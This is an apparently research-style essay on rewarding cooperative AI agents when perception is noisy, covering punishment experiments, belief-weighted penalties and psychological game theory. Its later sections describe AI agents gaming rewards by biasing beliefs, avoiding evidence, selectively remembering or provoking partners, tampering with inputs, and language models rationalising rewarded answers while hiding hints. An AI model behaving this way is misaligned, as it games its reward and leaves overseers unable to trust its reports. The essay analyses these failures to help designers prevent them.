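Under noise, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but after fines and the cost of punishing, people earned less than when nobody could punish. This loss was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment brought net profits back to roughly the level without punishment.

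The formula for deterrence doesn't explain this, because a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 10% leave 90% of the deterrent intact. Part of the explanation is that contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. Ambrus and Greiner found that this reaction was weaker, but still present, when the record was wrong. Players also kept paying for regular punishment throughout the game.

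Base rates have the same effect here as in the first table. The average contributions imply that about 8% of "no contribution" records were false under regular punishment and about 29% under strong punishment. Players still did better under strong punishment, because there were far fewer "no contribution" records to punish.

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) used a different kind of noise, in which each contribution had a 10% or 50% chance of appearing as a random amount (described in van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017, *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*). People still punished, sometimes punishing contributors by mistake, and punishment was less effective at increasing cooperation and earnings than it was without noise.

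In their own experiment, with 252 people, van Miltenburg and colleagues gave each player a 20% chance of mistaking another player's cooperation for defection, or defection for cooperation. A punisher who fines apparent defectors six points then takes an average of 4.8 points from a defector and 1.2 from a cooperator. The difference, 3.6, is (0.8 − 0.2) × 6, as the formula predicts. Individual punishment still raised the chance of cooperating by 30 percentage points, compared with 42 without errors. But earnings fell by 1.7 points a round with errors, whereas they rose by 2.9 without them.

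The formula treats a rise in false alarms and an equal fall in detection as equally harmful. An experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) supports this. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports that wrongly showing a contribution as a failure to contribute undermined cooperation about as much as the opposite error. But players who could choose between the two errors disliked false accusations more. A designer who cares only about cooperation can trade one error for the other, but the people subject to the rule may object.

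### Noise in the size of the fine

Punishment can have unpredictable effects even when everyone knows who is guilty. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022), 320 people played in groups of four and saw every contribution correctly. In the control condition, each money unit spent on punishment removed three from the target. In the other conditions, the multiplier varied randomly from 2 to 4, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 6, with an average of three.

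Between the control and the noisiest condition, average profit fell from 10.1 to 5.6 units a round, and the chance that a player punished someone rose from 35% to 53%. Spending on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units. Players who cared only about averages shouldn't have changed their behavior, because the expected fine for a given amount of spending was the same. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable fines felt unfair and provoked spite, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

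A recent model seems to point the other way. Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, ask how a group can start an institution that punishes free-riders when joining benefits an agent only after enough others have joined. Agents in their simulation free-ride, contribute, or contribute and also monitor the others, and they imitate strategies that seem to do well. When each agent misjudged the expected punishment for free-riding by a random factor, the institution could form with fewer initial contributors and monitors.

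Anagnou and colleagues explain the contrast with Salahshour's experiment by saying that the noise in their model affects only how agents perceive the expected punishment, not the punishment itself. Another difference is that only free-riders pay fines in the model, so false accusations never give contributors a reason to stop contributing.

The noise also favours cooperation because it multiplies the punishment agents expect. An agent might think punishment is four times as heavy as it is, or a quarter as heavy. These errors are equally large as ratios, but the average of the two estimates is 2.125 times the true value, so on average agents expect too much punishment. When the researchers instead added or subtracted a random amount, the group moved unpredictably between cooperation and free-riding. The model therefore suggests that exaggerated fear of fines can help a group start cooperating,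 but it doesn't justify tolerating errors about who is guilty.

### What the designer can change

The most useful change is often to require more evidence. Suppose the agent fines a partner only when two cameras with independent errors both flag the act. Together they catch 81% of defections and wrongly flag 0.25% of cooperative acts. If 5% of acts are defections, the share of fines that fall on cooperators drops from 51% with one camera to about 6% with two. If 1% of acts are defections, it drops from 85% to 23%. Deterrence falls only slightly, from 0.85F to 0.81F. The agent that earned one point for a just fine and lost two for an unjust one would now keep fining until defections fell to about 0.6% of acts.

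A rule that requires several punishers to agree depends on their willingness to punish. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested rules under which a fine took effect only if two or three players chose it. When players saw each other's actions accurately, these rules raised cooperation well above the level under individual punishment. When noise made those observations unreliable, the rules had almost no effect, partly because players became less willing to punish.

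The 2019 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner, with 480 people in groups of five, had the opposite result. Under the same 10% noise as in their earlier study, majority voting raised the average contribution from 18.8 to 27.6 out of 50, and profits from 50.9 to 58.0. Voting blocked punishment of people whose record showed that they had contributed, though it couldn't correct a false record, because all the players saw the same one. Punishment of recorded contributors was rare in van Miltenburg's experiment, so voting had less to prevent there.

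Another option is to grade fines by the harm done or by the probability of guilt. Scaling the fine to the harm, as Tang and colleagues do, limits what an innocent agent can lose over a minor accusation, but if the fine depends on the probability of guilt, the deterrent weakens as cooperation spreads. If a flagged agent pays F times that probability, the extra cost of defecting is 0.41F when 5% of acts are defections, but only 0.13F when 1% are. The results for strong punishment are also a reason not to assume that small fines are the safe choice under noise.

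Charging the agent for each punishment makes it less attractive to punish everyone. But a charge alone can't separate the guilty from the innocent, because the agent fines every flagged partner if the bonus for doing so is larger than the charge, and none if it is smaller. The charge is more useful when the bonus depends on confirmed guilt. With a charge of one point and a bonus of three, the agent fines a flagged partner when the chance of guilt is above one third. With the single camera, this holds when more than about 2.7% of acts are defections.

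With a central punisher, the designer doesn't need to reward the agents for punishing. A program can combine several sensors, keep applying the same fine when defections become rare, and punish without grudges. Human experiments give less support to letting one player decide punishments. In the 2019 experiment, average profits under noise were 45.9 when a randomly chosen group member decided for everyone, lower than under individual punishment or voting. That player could still act out of spite, so the result is weak evidence about a program with a fixed rule. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that agents in a decentralised network may be unable to agree on a central punisher they all trust.

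A central punisher's mistakes can also be hard to notice. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin (2026) simulated a regulator that punished posts flagged as dangerous by a noisy classifier. The 240 learning agents were in separate communities linked by a few well-connected users. When the classifier made many false accusations, the total usefulness of the posts stayed at about 2.21, the same as with perfect classification. But a measure that included enforcement costs and mistakes about those linking users more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088. A designer should therefore record how many cooperators pay fines, and which ones, as well as how much the agents cooperate.

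## Basing the reward on the agent's belief about the other agent

A deployed system seldom learns what the partner did, but it can estimate the probability, b, that the partner cooperated. A belief-based rule uses b to set the penalty for defecting. Under the belief-weighted rule, an agent that defects loses ξ × b. With ξ = 3, it loses nothing when b = 0, 1.5 points when b = 0.5, and three points when b = 1. Under a threshold rule, it loses three points whenever b is above a set level, and nothing otherwise. Both rules need b to be estimated honestly, since an agent that can lower b can also lower its penalty.

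### Weighting the penalty or setting a threshold

If b is accurate, the belief-weighted penalty equals the average penalty the agent would receive if it were scored on the truth. The agent therefore learns the same behavior, defecting only when b is below 1/3. It may also learn faster, because the penalty varies less from round to round.

The table compares the two rules just after the agent has seen a defection. The error rate is 0.1, and the threshold rule applies the penalty when b is above 0.5.

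| Partner cooperates | b | Belief-weighted penalty | Agent's move | Threshold penalty | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.92 | 2.75 | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperate |
| 91% | 0.53 | 1.59 | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperate |
| 89% | 0.47 | 1.42 | Cooperate | 0 | Defect |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.92 | Defect | 0 | Defect |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Defect | 0 | Defect |

The usual cooperator, with p = 0.9, falls exactly on the threshold. If the code tests b > 0.5, the agent defects after every observed defection and wrongs this partner in 9% of rounds. If the code tests b ≥ 0.5, the agent never does.

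The agent's behavior also switches abruptly under the belief-weighted rule, but a mistake near the switching point loses few points. With a partner that cooperates 80% of the time, defecting after an observed defection yields only 0.08 points more than cooperating, so a slightly wrong estimate of p hardly matters. Under the threshold rule, the same error near the threshold can turn a gain of one point into a loss of two. The belief-weighted rule also penalizes repeated small risks. Ten defections at b = 0.1 lose the agent three points, whereas the threshold rule does not penalize them.

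The case for a threshold is that it separates the standard of proof from the size of the penalty. Suppose that defecting gains two points instead of one. Under the belief-weighted rule, the agent now defects whenever b is below 2/3, so it exploits the partner that usually cooperates after every observed defection. A threshold of 1/3 still protects that partner, because the three-point penalty is still larger than the gain. A designer who uses the belief-weighted rule has to scale ξ with the gain from defecting, which is easy in a matrix game but hard when that gain changes from one situation to the next. A threshold also gives a yes-or-no result that an auditor can check, and it doesn't deduct 0.3 points when the agent retaliates on evidence that is right nine times in ten.

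The belief-weighted rule is safer for a training reward in a game with known payoffs. The threshold rule is more useful where the stakes vary and the designer can keep the agent's belief b well away from the cut-off, such as by adding a second sensor.

### Keeping the belief up to date

So far, p has been a fixed habit of the partner. Over many rounds, the agent can do better by carrying forward its belief about the hidden state, which here is the partner's real move. To do this, it needs an error model, which gives the probability of each signal for each real move, and a model of the partner's policy, which gives the probability of the next move after each earlier one. In each round, the agent uses the policy model to turn its last belief into a new prior, then updates that prior on the new signal using Bayes' rule.

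Suppose the partner cooperates 95% of the time after cooperating and 45% of the time after defecting. In the long run it cooperates in 90% of rounds, like the usual cooperator, but its defections are clustered. The agent starts with a prior of 0.9, sees a defection, and lowers b to 0.5. Its prior for the next round is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it then sees a second defection, b falls to 0.21, and after a third, to 0.12. If the agent sees cooperation in the second round instead, b rises to 0.95.

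The belief-weighted penalties after those three defections are 1.5, 0.62 and 0.36 points, so the agent forgives the first defection and retaliates from the second onward, without needing an explicit rule about two defections in a row. If the partner's moves were independent from round to round, b would be 0.5 after every observed defection and the agent would forgive them all.

Many partners also respond to the agent's own moves, as tit for tat does. The policy model then needs a separate estimate for each pair of previous moves, and the agent usually has to learn these estimates during play.

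### An agent that infers intentions

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent of this kind for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's intended move flipped to its opposite with probability ε, and both players saw the executed moves. The hidden state was the pair of intended moves, and the executed moves were noisy signals of it. At ε = 0.1, both moves match the intended ones 81% of the time, exactly one is flipped 18% of the time, and both are flipped 1%.

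The agent knew these probabilities but not its partner's policy. It started by assuming that all transitions between pairs of intentions were equally likely, then learned the policy by counting how often each transition seemed to occur. It chose its moves by active inference, a method from neuroscience in which an agent values a plan both for leading to outcomes the agent prefers and for the information the plan will reveal. Here, a plan could reveal what the partner currently intended or how the partner tended to respond.

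For comparison, Mahadew and Shock used a plain agent that ran on the same method but treated executed moves as the whole state, so it could not represent that a partner meant to cooperate and failed. Each pairing played 30 runs of 5,000 rounds at six error rates from 0 to 0.25.

The belief-based agent attributes a single observed defection to error when b, now the probability that the partner meant to cooperate, is above one half. This requires a prior above 1 − ε. The prior must be above 0.9 at ε = 0.1, but only above 0.85 at ε = 0.15, because a defection is weaker evidence of hostility when errors are more common.

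Against tit for tat, the belief-based agent cooperated more and scored higher than the plain agent, although the two converged at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.1, the belief-based agent spent roughly the first 25 rounds learning how its partner responded, then cooperated about 90% of the time. The advantage may be small, however. In the shorter runs Mahadew and Shock used to choose each agent's settings, the two agents' average scores against tit for tat with the chosen settings never differed by more than 0.05 points a round, and the plain agent was sometimes ahead.

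Both agents needed more than their beliefs to succeed. When the researchers removed the value of information and left only the preference for high payoffs, mutual cooperation with tit for tat stayed below 20% of rounds, compared with 70% for the full belief-based agent at ε = 0.1. An agent that never tested its partner's responses didn't learn that cooperation would lead to high payoffs.

Good inference didn't make the agents moral either. Against Pavlov, the strategy that cooperates only after both players have made the same move, both agents learned to defect repeatedly whenever there was any noise. Pavlov responds to repeated defection by alternating between cooperating and defecting, so the agent averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, as much as from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, it would average only 2.5, so the temptation to defect would be weaker. But an agent that pursues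 payoffs will use an accurate belief about its partner to exploit that partner if doing so increases its payoff, and only the penalty can prevent this.

### Why two such agents stopped cooperating

When two belief-based agents played each other, they cooperated almost perfectly without noise. At ε = 0.05, they still cooperated better than two plain agents. Between ε = 0.10 and 0.15, their mutual cooperation dropped sharply, from about 60% of rounds to 25%, while cooperation between plain agents declined gradually.

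An obvious explanation would be that the agents could no longer distinguish errors from hostility. To test it, Mahadew and Shock considered the five rounds over which the agent planned ahead. Let p be the learned probability that a partner who has been cooperating intends to cooperate again. The chance that it does so for h rounds in a row is pʰ. If the agent sees k defections in h rounds, it should still blame errors when

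pʰ · εᵏ(1−ε)ʰ⁻ᵏ > (1−pʰ) · (1−ε)ᵏεʰ⁻ᵏ

The left side is the probability that the partner meant to cooperate throughout and errors produced the k defections. The right side is the probability that the partner meant to defect throughout and errors produced the other moves. With h = 1 and k = 1, the condition reduces to p > 1 − ε. The results for five rounds, with the values of p that the agents had learned after 500 rounds of play, were:

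| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned p | 0.954 | 0.907 | 0.761 |
| p needed to forgive one defection | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Chance of cooperative intent for five rounds | 79% | 61% | 26% |
| Defections forgiven in five rounds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative partner passes this test | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Hostile partner passes this test | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Actual mutual cooperation | 80% | 60% | 25% |

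The test for hostility works almost as well at ε = 0.15 as at 0.05, but p falls sharply, from 0.907 to 0.761. With the lower p, b after one observed defection is only 0.36. If p had stayed at 0.907, b would have been 0.63, and the agent would have been more forgiving than at ε = 0.05.

The learned p fell because each agent was learning from the other's retaliation. An error makes one agent's belief drop below one half, so it defects deliberately. The other agent correctly concludes that this defection was intended, and defects too. Both then count these rounds as evidence about how the other behaves, which lowers p and makes the next retaliation more likely. This couldn't happen against tit for tat, which has no beliefs to update.

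The five-round test is easy because it compares a partner that always intended to cooperate with one that never did. Telling one deliberate defection from one accident is much harder, and the belief after a single signal depends heavily on p. This is another reason to attribute the collapse to the prior. The close match between actual cooperation and the chance of five cooperative intentions is weaker evidence because it rests on only three error rates, as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge.

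The agents were less fragile when they revised their policy models less often and when they started out expecting reciprocity. In the shorter runs, two agents that planned five rounds ahead at ε = 0.1 cooperated in 74% of rounds if they revised their models every 50 rounds, but in only 17% if they did so every five rounds, because frequent revision let a few unlucky rounds change the prior. At ε = 0.15, agents that started out expecting reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents with no initial expectation and 14% for agents that expected defection. The researchers tested these starting priors only between two similar agents, so the results don't show how much an agent that expects reciprocity would lose against a partner that always defects.

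The main limitation for designing a moral reward is that these agents pursued only game payoffs, so their beliefs affected their choices but not their rewards. A penalty of ξ × b might well have helped. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and ξ = 3, an agent considering only the current round would still cooperate at b = 0.36, because the expected penalty of 1.08 slightly exceeds the one-point gain from defecting. Fewer retaliations should then keep p higher, but nobody has run that experiment.

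Noise changed some of the moves the agents made, but they saw every executed move correctly, so b was a belief about what the partner meant to do. A penalty that uses this b protects partners that meant to cooperate, which fits the intention reading of the cooperator rule. Under the act reading, an observed defection would always permit retaliation. Private perception errors would add another difficulty, because an agent wouldn't know what its partner had seen.

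The belief-based agent had an advantage over the plain agent because only it was given the true error rate. Mahadew and Shock argue that the plain agent couldn't have made proper use of the rate, but they also report that a plain agent with a prior adjusted for noise recovers much of the difference. A deployed agent would have to estimate the error rate ε, and a belief-weighted penalty is sensitive to that estimate. If the true rate is 0.1 but the program uses 0.05, b for the usual cooperator after an observed defection is 0.32 instead of 0.5. The penalty falls to 0.96, just below the gain from defecting, and true violations rise from zero to 9% of rounds.

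### Motives that depend on beliefs

Economists have studied rewards that depend on beliefs since the 1980s. In an ordinary game, payoffs depend only on what the players do. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) let payoffs also depend on what the players believe. Others have since used this framework, called psychological game theory, to model guilt, anger, reciprocity and concern for one's image. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, a survey by Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2022), gives the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty about disappointing the driver. If the driver expects a tip of τ and gets t, the passenger loses t in money and, if t is less than τ, also suffers guilt proportional to τ − t. A passenger who is sensitive enough to guilt gives exactly what they think the driver expects.

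By this standard, the threshold rule is a more unusual reward than the belief-weighted one. As long as the agent can't influence b, a penalty of ξ × b leads to the same choices as an ordinary penalty on the partner's hidden move, because it is the average of that penalty. The threshold penalty is zero at b = 0.1 and b = 0.4 but three at b = 0.6, and no fixed penalties for "the partner cooperated" and "the partner defected" average to all three values.

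Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) applied the framework to reciprocity. In the model, a player is kind if it gives the other more than a fair payoff, defined as the midpoint between the most and the least it could have given, leaving out options that would be worse for both. Players get extra utility from being kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are unkind.

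Rabin shows that payoffs based only on actions can't express preferences that depend on the other person's perceived intentions. Two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers opera and the other boxing. Suppose the boxing fan goes to the match. If the opera fan thinks the boxing fan expected company there, going along is best. If the opera fan thinks the boxing fan knew they would be at the opera and stayed away out of spite, the opera fan may prefer to stay at the opera and return the insult. The boxing fan does the same thing in both cases, so payoffs based only on actions can't make going to the match strictly better in one case and staying at the opera strictly better in the other.

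In Rabin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria, meaning outcomes in which each player's choice is best given beliefs that turn out to be correct. But money can still outweigh fairness. If the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 are multiplied by X, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when X is below 1/2, while mutual defection is an equilibrium for every positive X.

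Beliefs matter more when one player moves first. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended the model to such games by letting players reassess each other's kindness after every move. A player's utility is its own payoff plus a weighted product of its own kindness and the kindness it perceives in the other player.

Suppose the agent moves first, the partner copies its move, and the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner expects cooperation, it plans to give the agent 3 when it could have given 0, so its kindness is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If it expects defection, it plans to give 1 when it could have given 4, so its kindness is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The agent's own kindness is 1 if it cooperates, since the partner then gets 3, and −1 if it defects, since the partner then gets 1. With a weight of 1, the agent's utility is:

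| Partner expects the agent to | Partner's kindness | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Defect | −1.5 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

The partner follows the same policy in both rows, and the agent knows it. Yet the agent cooperates if it thinks the partner expects cooperation and defects if it thinks the partner expects defection. Either expectation proves correct, so there are two equilibria, a cooperative one in which each player gets 3 points and a hostile one in which each gets 1. The hostile equilibrium disappears if the agent's weight on reciprocity is below 2/3. A designer who rewards an agent for returning kindness could therefore get cooperation from one training run and hostility from another, even if everything both agents saw was accurate.

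Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory assumes that players observe every move and that an unexpected defection is deliberate rather than a slip. They need this assumption so that the second player has a motive to retaliate, but it rules out the inference that Mahadew and Shock's agent makes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg credit a 2010 paper by Alexander Sebald with adding chance moves to the theory, which allows players to ask whether a result was intended.

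The cooperator rule doesn't depend on what the partner expected, so it is simpler to apply than a rule about kindness. It can still produce two lasting outcomes, in each of which the agents' beliefs come true, when two agents use the combined reward with a belief-weighted penalty and consider only the current round. At ε = 0.1, both keep cooperating despite the defections they observe if each thinks the other cooperates at least 82% of the time, and both keep defecting despite the cooperation they observe if each thinks that figure is below about 5%. Both outcomes would also be possible if the scorer had access to the real moves, because the rule protects only cooperators. Starting agents with a high prior, as in the experiment above, is one way to favour the better outcome.

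### Asking a language model what it believes

With a language model, a designer might take b or the prior from the model's own statements about its partner. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, give some reason for caution. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the moral version gave equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

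The examples for both versions assumed the same beliefs about other players, taken from an experiment with people. After training, the researchers asked each version for its strategy and beliefs.

| Probability of cooperating | As first mover | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief used in training | 33% | 28% | 11% |
| Moral version, belief about others | 85% | 80% | 17% |
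| Moral version, own strategy | 98% | 89% | 6% |
| Self-interested version, belief about others | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Self-interested version, own strategy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The moral version predicted that others would behave much as it did, although its training examples assumed far less cooperation. Perhaps it learned to treat the question "what if the other player did the same?" as a prediction that they would, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. Training didn't reward either version for its beliefs, since both learned by imitating the worked examples.

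Such a shift would change a belief-weighted penalty considerably. In the human experiment, people moving first cooperated 30% of the time. If the agent sees such a partner defect and its sensor is wrong one time in ten, b should be about 0.05. With the moral version's prior of 85%, b would be 0.39, and the penalty would be just large enough to make the agent cooperate. This error favours the partner, who could exploit it if they noticed it.

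A model's stated beliefs may also have little to do with what it does. The self-interested version always cooperated as first mover, even though defecting would have given it a higher payoff if its stated beliefs were right. Before using a model's statements to calculate b, a designer should compare them with the partner's actual moves in a simulator and check that the model's choices change when its stated beliefs do.

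## Preventing the agent from believing what pays

Suppose a partner who usually cooperates appears to defect. The agent's honest belief that the partner in fact cooperated is b = 0.5. Under the belief-weighted rule, defecting then gains one point and loses 1.5, a net loss of 0.5, so the agent cooperates. If training can push b down to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.3 and defecting brings a net gain of 0.7, although the probability that the partner cooperated is still 0.5. True violations rise from zero to 9% of rounds. If b fell to zero after every signal, the agent would defect in every round, and 90% of rounds would be violations.

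A belief of 0.1 wouldn't look strange to an auditor, because an honest agent would hold the same belief about a partner that cooperates half the time.

### How training lowers the belief

Most methods for training a neural network work out how a small change in each of its adjustable numbers would affect the expected reward, then move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it. That direction is the gradient. Suppose one network produces both the belief b and the probability π of defecting after an observed defection. Compared with always cooperating, its expected reward is

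J = π(1 − ξb)

and a small training step changes it by

ΔJ = (1 − ξb)Δπ − ξπΔb

The part with Δπ is ordinary learning about which move to make. The part with Δb rewards any fall in b, whatever the partner did, as long as the agent sometimes defects. Raising the penalty ξ strengthens the pressure to lower b.

At b = 0.5, training also makes defection less likely, which weakens the pressure to lower b, but b falls faster than the chance of defecting. In the simplest case, the belief and the move each have one adjustable number, and both probabilities start at 50%. The chance of defecting drops only to about 47% before b falls below 1/3. From then on, defecting earns more reward than cooperating, and the fall in b and the rise in defection reinforce each other. If the agent starts out defecting only 5% of the time, the same thing happens about ten times more slowly.

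This calculation assumes that the training code treats the penalty as a formula and follows the gradient through b. Many reinforcement learning methods treat the reward as a plain number, which removes the direct pressure on b. The pressure returns if the agent produces the belief partly at random, for example as a sentence in a language model's reasoning. A model might write "it probably defected" before some moves and "that may have been a misreading" before others. If the scorer takes b from that sentence, the model gets a higher reward when it blames the partner, so training makes blaming more common. Training ten agents and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect.

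### Four routes to a convenient belief

The most direct way for the agent to reach the belief that earns it more reward is to interpret the evidence with a bias. After observing a defection, it reaches b = 0.1 if it assumes that an agent that usually cooperates does so only half the time, or if it assumes that its sensor is wrong one time in 82 when the true rate is one in ten.

An agent can also avoid checking what its partner did. Suppose a partner cooperates 89% of the time and a sensor reports that it defected, so b is 0.47. The agent can check a second, independent sensor for free. Under the threshold rule, it can defect now and gain one point, since b is below 0.5. If it checks, there is a 48% chance that the second sensor shows cooperation, which raises b to 0.89 and makes defecting unprofitable. Checking therefore lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.48 points. Under the belief-weighted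 rule, checking raises expected reward by 0.38 points, because the agent would otherwise cooperate, and a second "defected" signal makes it safe to defect. This is a strong argument for weighting the penalty by b.

The third route is choosing what to remember, which can distort the agent's estimate of p even if every memory is accurate. If the agent estimates p from 1,000 past moves, 900 of them cooperative, its estimate is 0.9. If it remembers every defection but forgets half of the cooperative moves, the estimate falls to 0.82, the point at which it starts to defect after an observed defection. If it remembers every defection but only one cooperative move in nine, its estimate of p is 0.5 and b is 0.1.

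Finally, the agent can provoke the partner into defecting. With the payoffs used here, this seldom benefits the agent against tit for tat, since an agent that defects throughout soon gets one point a round instead of three. Provocation is more attractive when the rule doesn't count the provoking act. A robot could crowd a doorway until another robot can't give way, and then treat it as a defector.

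An agent can take any of these routes without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raised the reward. An agent that plans ahead could also take one deliberately, and to avoid looking or to provoke its partner, it only needs to foresee the effect of an ordinary action. Only biased reading and selective memory are self-deception in the strict sense, because in them reward rather than evidence changes the belief. An agent that didn't look can still hold the belief its evidence supports, and an agent that provoked its partner is right that the partner defected. An auditor who compares b with the agent's evidence will therefore detect biased reading, but will detect selective memory only if they have a separate copy of the history.

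### Experiments with people

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested whether people think worse of others when they have more to gain from it. An "allocator" and a "seller" each had ten tokens. The allocator could take tokens from the seller or give some away. The seller chose whether to convert all the tokens at two pesos each, or at one peso each in return for a private payment of ten pesos. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two, but sellers didn't know about these limits, so the limits couldn't affect their choices. Allocators who could take eight took more and were more likely to believe that sellers had accepted the payment, even when they could win a prize for an accurate guess.

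Later experiments give this finding mixed support. In *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2023) ran a similar experiment with 118 people in Cologne and found the reverse. Of the allocators who could take only two tokens, 86% thought their own seller had taken the payment, compared with 57% of those who could take eight. In fact, 80% of sellers took it.

Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, reproduced the original difference with a larger sample in Switzerland, but they also asked neutral observers to guess what the sellers had done. Allocators who could take a lot were about as accurate as the observers, while those who could take only a little judged the sellers too favorably. In a second game, a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from taking it later. These players' predictions about the opponent were almost identical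 to those of observers with nothing at stake. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people also like to believe that others are kind, which offsets the motive to think badly of them. An artificial agent lacks this offsetting motive unless it comes from the designer or the training data.

The evidence that people avoid information is stronger. In the experiments in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people divided money with a stranger. In one version, they chose between $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger, or $5 for each (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most people chose the equal split when they knew the consequences and decided alone. When the stranger's payoff was hidden but they could click a button to reveal it, many chose not to, and fair choices became rarer. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result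 in a double-blind experiment.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained, and Vu and colleagues found that this lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

Most of these experiments concern gifts to strangers, whereas the cooperator rule is about returning cooperation. Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite a 2014 study by van der Weele and others in which people did not use this kind of excuse when they had a kindness to return. All of the human evidence applies to artificial agents only by analogy. People in the experiments have a self-image, while an agent under a belief-based penalty has only its reward, and holding the convenient belief directly raises that reward.

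### Agents that corrupt their own inputs

The theory of idealised agents addresses the problem more directly. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They considered four kinds of agent with unlimited computing power. One that maximises a reward signal sets the box to show the highest reward. One that wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal uses the box to produce them.

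An agent rewarded for predicting its observations correctly also uses the box. It feeds itself a predictable sequence and stops observing the world, where its predictions might be wrong. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it gains from observations that rule out possible worlds and learns nothing from observations it made up itself. Rewarding accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that an agent will try to find out what is true.

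Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied a belief-based reward as a remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their example, an agent gets reward for moving diamonds into a goal area, but it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. If the reward is computed from the camera image, the agent can get it by using the pictures. Computing the reward from the agent's belief about where the diamonds are prevents this, provided the agent knows that it put the pictures there.

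An agent might then try to change its predictive model, the part that turns observations into beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it plans. If it considers that a changed model would lead its future self to pursue something else, it may have a reason to protect the model. If it plans as though its current model will guide all its later choices, it has no reason to influence the model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if a partner can read the agent's beliefs.

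These results cover what an agent has reason to do, but not changes that the training procedure makes to the agent. In the calculation with π and b, the agent never chooses to alter its belief, and might prefer to keep it, but the gradient lowers b anyway. A designer therefore has to protect the belief from the training procedure as well as from the agent's plans.

### What language models do

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reward can distort a model's reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers, to reach particular conclusions. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded it for favoring a particular option, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite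 of what it had been rewarded for.

As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and wrote more strained arguments for doing so. One model justified taking money now by supposing that it might not need it in a year. Howe and Carroll distinguish this from hiding one's reasons. A written argument can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still be biased towards the answer that training rewarded. Asking an agent to report its belief sincerely therefore doesn't protect against this bias, because the sincere belief may itself be biased.

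This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning, although Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and on one base model. It is only indirect evidence about belief-weighted penalties, because the models weren't estimating what another agent had done, and their reward depended on their answers rather than on a stated probability.

The bias may not show in the written reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and defended it without mentioning the hint. A classifier that used the model's internal activity from before it started writing predicted this about as well as another language model that read the whole argument. The classifier did better when it used activity from after the argument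 was complete. The hints came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how to detect such reasoning but provides little evidence about whether reward causes it.

Two studies are relevant to whether agents avoid looking at evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models decided whether to launch a system, such as one for detecting fraud, and could inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When inspecting lost no points and created no obligations, every model always inspected. The table shows the results when inspecting lost 60 points.

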